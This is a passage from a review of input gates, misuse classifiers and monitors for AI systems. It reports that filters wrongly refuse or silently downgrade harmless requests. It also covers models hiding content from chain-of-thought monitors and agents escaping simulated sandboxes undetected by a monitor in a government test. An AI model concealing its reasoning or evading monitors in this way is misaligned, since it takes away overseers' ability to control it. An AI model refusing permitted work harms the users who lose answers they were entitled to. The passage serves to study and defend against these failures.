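In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) interpret the certification guidance on input monitoring as requiring a system to supervise environmental conditions during operation and to check whether they match the distribution of the training data. These two requirements correspond to the first two landing monitors. The landing study shows that meeting both does not guarantee that the remaining answers are much more reliable, and that a system may lack the sensors to check every condition in its own definition.

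Two further documents are moving this guidance towards regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA says the specifications should also allow AI to spread to more areas of aviation later. In June 2026, it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until August 12. This version adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A monitor in such a system could not rely on handing control to a pilot in the cockpit, so its designers would need another safe fallback.

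In a paper prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says companies should provide evidence, including from performance monitoring, that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, whether its tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the company will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

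These questions include no maximum for false admissions or false refusals. The paper says only that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. An applicant would therefore have to justify its own figures, and an authority could reasonably ask how those figures compare with the results of rejecting the same number of inputs at random.

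## Screening inputs to general-purpose AI models

A landing system performs one task, but a general-purpose model accepts almost any text or image, so its developers have more trouble specifying which inputs it should not judge. Some of their gates check whether an image can support an answer, as a clinic's gate does. Others screen for dangerous requests, which the main model may be able to answer well.

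### Questions about blank or mismatched images

When researchers showed the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a blank image and asked where the colon was most prominent, it placed the colon in the upper right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) calls such an answer a "mirage", a term from earlier research. Mirages are hard to notice because an answer about a misrouted scan or an old screenshot reads just like an answer about the right image.

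Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They asked each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field, and an image from a different field. Without extra training, the models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the unsuitable images. An AI judge scored the answers, and human checkers found that it counted too many as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

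Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It penalises a model according to how little probability the model gave to the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the image V, and answers as well as it can from the question Q alone, has an average penalty only slightly worse than the best possible one if the image adds little information. The difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

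H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given the image V as well. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions with a particular wording, and the image always determines the answer. Seeing the image then reduces the uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 0, so a model that ignores the image loses 0.29 bits of information about the answer. It would lose a full bit if both answers were equally common. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

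The obvious remedy is to add such images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown with the question | Outcome measured | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From a different field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
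| Right image | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

All 15 retrained versions in the study had the fewest mirages on blank images and the most on wrong images from the same field. Out-of-distribution detectors have similar trouble with unseen diseases, but this task is harder because another patient's chest X-ray may be an ordinary input that doesn't match the question.

The results depended heavily on the choice of training examples. A version trained on right images and blank ones refused every blank image but gave mirages for 92% of the wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image also did little to reduce mirages, leaving the overall rate at 77%.

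### A gate compared with retraining

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a gatekeeper to screen its inputs. Ahmed and colleagues tested eight published detectors, including one that scores how well an image matches the question and one that uses the main model's internal features. The table compares these two with other approaches on a separate set of 500 questions.

| Approach | Mirages on unsuitable images | False refusals | Right images answered correctly |
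|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Gate comparing image and question | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Gate reading internal features | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Retrained model | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| Instruction to decline when unsure of the evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% | – |
| Instruction to check the image first | 0.8% | 71.4% | – |

The gates prevented mirages about as well as retraining did, but they left fewer correct answers. Retraining can change an answer, whereas a gate can only discard it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also the easiest of the ten models to protect, since it gave the fewest mirages initially. When a gate admits an unsuitable image, the main model is as likely to give a mirage as it was before. With false refusals held equal, retraining led to clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons across models, and the image-and-question gate did so in 1.

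None of these settings looks practical for a service where most people upload the right picture. The gate that compares image and question refused a quarter of the right images, and if mismatched uploads were rare, nearly all of its refusals would be mistakes. The refusal threshold can be adjusted, even for a retrained model. Ahmed and colleagues made refusals slightly less likely as the model began its answer, which cut one version's false refusals from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

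### Medical models as their own gatekeepers

A medical vision-language model might be able to screen its own inputs, as a radiologist checks that a scan shows the right body part before reading it. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,880 puzzles, each a grid of four or nine medical images. In most grids, one image does not belong because, for example, it shows a different body part or is upside down. The other 705 grids have no odd image. The model has to find the odd image or recognise that there isn't one.

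The table shows 5 of the 17 models and a human expert.

| | Accuracy when one image was wrong | Accuracy on normal grids | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1% | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 75.4% | 25.6% | 55.5% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B, a medical model | 44.6% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% | 44.0% |
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% | 88.4% |

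No model had a higher mean accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemini-2.0-Flash was better at spotting problems, but as a gate it would also have flagged three out of four normal sets. The newer-generation Qwen3-VL-8B found a few more of the odd images than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it almost never accepted a normal grid.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. MedGemma was right 86% of the time when it could state the odd image's position freely, but 24% of the time when it had to choose from a list. A developer who tested only one format could badly misjudge the gatekeeper's accuracy.

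These puzzles differ somewhat from a clinic gate's task, which is usually to judge one image or one patient's set. Khan and colleagues also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. But a model's skill at finding faults is a poor predictor of its false refusals, so a developer would have to measure both for any newer model.

### Filters for dangerous requests

A gatekeeper may need to block a request that is clear and that a strong model could answer well, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Developers mostly build such filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for hacking.

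Anthropic's first filters of this type were two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's reply. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews these safeguards, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous answers from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the extra computing by counting the tokens (pieces of text) that each classifier would have to process in 1,000 real exchanges.

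The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, examines each reply together with the request that led to it. It works in stages:

1. While the main model writes, a linear probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It averages this score over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.
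2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange. This classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.
3. The system combines the two scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

Unlike the gates in a clinic's series, the probe cannot refuse anything by itself and can only ask for a closer look. If the probe escalates a share s₁ of dangerous exchanges and f₁ of harmless ones, and the next stage refuses shares s₂ and f₂ of what it receives, then

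dangerous exchanges caught = s₁·s₂

harmless exchanges refused = f₁·f₂

Suppose the probe escalates 98% of dangerous exchanges and 5.5% of harmless ones to a classifier, which refuses 95% of the dangerous exchanges it receives and 0.9% of the harmless ones. Together they refuse 93% of all dangerous exchanges and only 0.05% of harmless ones. The classifier never sees the 2% of dangerous exchanges that the probe misses, so developers set the probe's threshold low and let the classifier clear most of the exchanges the probe flags.

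Cunningham and colleagues explain that OpenAI's filter first uses a fast classifier to determine whether an exchange is about biology and, if it is, runs a check for danger that takes more compute. OpenAI activated its biological and chemical safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, when it launched the product in July 2025 (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a probe with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies exchanges that score above or below both thresholds, and a full language model examines only those that score in between.

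### Computing cost and false refusals

The cost of a cascade per exchange is

c₁ + q·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the next one, and q the share of traffic that gets both. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, the first check was a small language model that cost a third as much as the next one, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. A probe costs almost nothing, because the main model has already computed the numbers it reads. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

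The table shows their results for four systems. Paid testers searched for "serious failures", meaning methods that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious failures found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
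| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and easy to verify. The last system's improvement in safety is less certain, because testers found only one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the earliest system's failure rate, they would have expected between three and four, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. One failure is also too few to tell whether the probe system is safer than the cascade of two language models.

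The refusal rate for the probe system comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the filter running in the background. Of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system flagged about 500 for refusal. Some of those 500 were dangerous, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged. No gate in the eye-screening studies had a rate nearly this low. But if only one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous, at least four in five of the flagged exchanges would be harmless.

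Those mistakes probably affect some users much more than others, just as a clinic's refusals affect older patients more. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The filter may therefore flag a biology teacher's requests far more often than it flags requests on average.

A developer can reduce misses by escalating more exchanges, but this takes more compute and may not always be worthwhile. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), widening the range of uncertain scores at which a lightweight classifier escalated cases made almost no difference to accuracy on four test sets.

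### What users get after a refusal

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had unusually strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the service switch to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Fable 5 had the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public. A missed request could therefore do more harm than with earlier models, which justifies a stricter threshold under the cost rule.

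Passing the request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing to answer, since most people with a harmless question still get a reasonable reply. But Anthropic at first switched requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. It estimated that these requests made up 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After complaints, the company apologised and made the switching visible. Programs that use the model through Anthropic's interface would also receive a reason for each refusal, Fortune reported the next day.

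It matters that users can see when a weaker model has answered their request, for the same reason that IDx-DR reports "insufficient quality" instead of "no disease detected". A researcher who doesn't know about the switch may take the weaker model's mistakes for the stronger model's judgement, and cannot report that the request was wrongly refused.

Another option is to answer part of the question. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI argues that yes-or-no refusal works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. OpenAI therefore trained the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules. This changes the main model instead of screening its inputs. As with retraining for mismatched images, the system does not have to discard the whole answer.

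In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

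### Which lessons carry over

Clinical gates work within a stated scope, such as retinal photographs of adults with diabetes. A narrow product built on a general-purpose model can also have a stated scope, so FarmerChat's gate can reasonably reject any photograph without a plant. An ordinary chat service has no comparable limit on suitable inputs, because poems, tax forms and questions about enzymes are all legitimate. Measuring how unusual a request is would not help much, since most unusual requests are harmless and a dangerous one may be worded plainly. Developers therefore have to define what is forbidden, and a broad topic such as biology is much easier to define than the dangerous part of it.

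Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are better placed in this respect because whoever runs one can list the files, websites and programs it may use, and ordinary software can block everything else. This resembles the verifier that Wan and colleagues analysed. However, such a list does not show whether a permitted action is the right one at that moment.

If a clinic's gate misses 5% of bad photographs this month, it will probably miss about 5% next month unless the equipment or patients change, because cataracts and dirty lenses do not change in response to the gate. The same reasoning applies to vision-language models, since mismatched images also mostly arise by accident. But people who want dangerous answers choose their inputs deliberately and can keep trying. If a filter missed 1% of attempts at random, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at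 least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A person who learned from each refusal would do better, so a miss rate measured on one set of attempts predicts little about the next.

A developer can still set the false refusal rate from a sample of ordinary conversations, because harmless requests are not chosen to defeat the filter. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar approach, setting their classifiers to flag 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. This method does not work for misses, so they paid people to search for failures. The number of hours searched without a success is a more useful measure of misses than a percentage, but it depends on who is searching. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that defeated the cascade of two language models on a wide range of questions, though with substantial effort.

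When the main model is an agent, it may produce the unsuitable input itself, since each action it proposes is an input to whatever checks it, whereas a photograph taken in a clinic comes from outside the model.

Testing a gate also requires knowing the right decision. In eye screening, a specialist can establish it by widening the patient's pupils and examining the retina. Ahmed and colleagues knew which images were wrong because they had swapped them, yet when the wrong image came from the same field, two human annotators still disagreed on a third of the answers they checked (46 of 140). The right decision is harder to establish for dangerous requests, because the same question about a virus may come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and the text may not show which. The tests of Anthropic's filters avoid the question of intent by scoring how much dangerous detail an answer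 contains. That works for test questions chosen in advance, but nobody knows how many dangerous exchanges in real traffic went unnoticed.

A simulated test gives an agent's monitor a clearer standard. If researchers build a restricted environment, they can check whether the agent got out. Real tasks are often less clear, because an action may go against the user's intentions without breaking any written rule.

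Chat models compare well with clinics on fallbacks. Declining to answer takes no time and leaves nothing half finished, and the user can rephrase a harmless question or look elsewhere. A refusal can still hurt someone with an urgent medical question, or a security engineer trying to repair a fault before others exploit it. An agent is more like the drone that has to land somewhere, because stopping it halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than finishing or never starting. False alarms also build up, as they did for the braking car. A monitor that wrongly stopped 0.05% of steps, independently, would interrupt about 10% of tasks with 200 steps.

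Finally, a gatekeeper can detect blur from a patient's photograph alone, but screening inputs to a general-purpose model may require more context. A vision-language model's gate needs both the picture and the question to find a mismatch between them. A chat filter may need the whole conversation, which is one reason Anthropic now judges requests and replies together. With agents, even a complete view of one step may not be enough. Deleting a folder is routine if the agent has just copied it to a safe place, but disastrous if the copy failed. A monitor has to track earlier steps and their results, because it would give both deletions the same score if it examined each action separately.

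### The case for weaker gates

Most filters are smaller than the models they protect, because running a second copy of the main model on every exchange would roughly double the cost. Researchers disagree about whether a weak filter can protect a strong model.

One argument for gatekeeper models is that recognising a request is easier than answering it. For example, a classifier can recognise a question about making a nerve agent without knowing how to make one. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model, and testers found only two serious failures in 226,000 attempts.

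A probe also avoids part of the problem, because it uses the strong model's own processing of the request. If the main model has worked out what an obscure question means, the activations that the probe reads may reflect that understanding. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to get dangerous answers, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with that classifier's scores than two separate language models' scores did with each other. This makes the probe and the classifier more useful together, for the reasons given in the discussion of dependent errors.

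A filter can also be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to use alone. If it stops most people who would misuse a model and forces the rest to spend many hours getting past it, it reduces harm, especially when combined with other measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this combination as defence in depth, with isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025) that it expected new weaknesses to emerge and planned to keep improving its safeguards. This approach is reasonable if a failure does limited damage before someone finds and repairs it. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where a single successful attempt could cause great harm.

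### The case against them

The opposing argument is that a strong model can understand or do things that a weaker gate cannot follow. The best recent evidence concerns agents. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. The technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

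Written reasoning can help a weaker monitor follow a stronger model, because it breaks a hard problem into steps that are easier to check. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports an institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although this is hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

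OpenAI's own research supports this. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, and that later training can increase its control over what it writes. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

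In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45).

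That test favored the agent over the monitor, because the researchers used the weakest environment available and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 also reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. The figures show that stronger agents get past a monitor more often, as the argument predicts, but not that every weaker monitor must fail.

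The escape test also differs from screening a chat request. In a chat, the danger usually comes from the user, and the main model is not trying to get the request past the filter. Its activations can even help the probe. In the escape test, the monitored model had been instructed to escape and chose its own actions. The case for weaker gates is therefore stronger for chat models than for agents, although Anthropic's decision to hold back new models shows that a chat filter can fall behind too.

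Using a monitor as strong as the agent would close some of the gap but take substantial computing power. *Exstill* notes that this is true of OpenAI's monitoring of every exchange in which Astra uses tools. OpenAI's system for reasoning about safety examines only what smaller classifiers select, so its coverage still depends on weaker models. To avoid delays, it also sometimes runs after the reply has been sent, when it can help investigators but can no longer prevent the harm.

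A direct test would put the same gate in front of a series of increasingly capable models, as Terrosi and colleagues did with a safety monitor and five versions of a driving controller. In Anthropic's published comparisons, by contrast, both the gate and the main model changed between the first system and the last. The separate request and reply classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the probe system guarded Sonnet 4.5.
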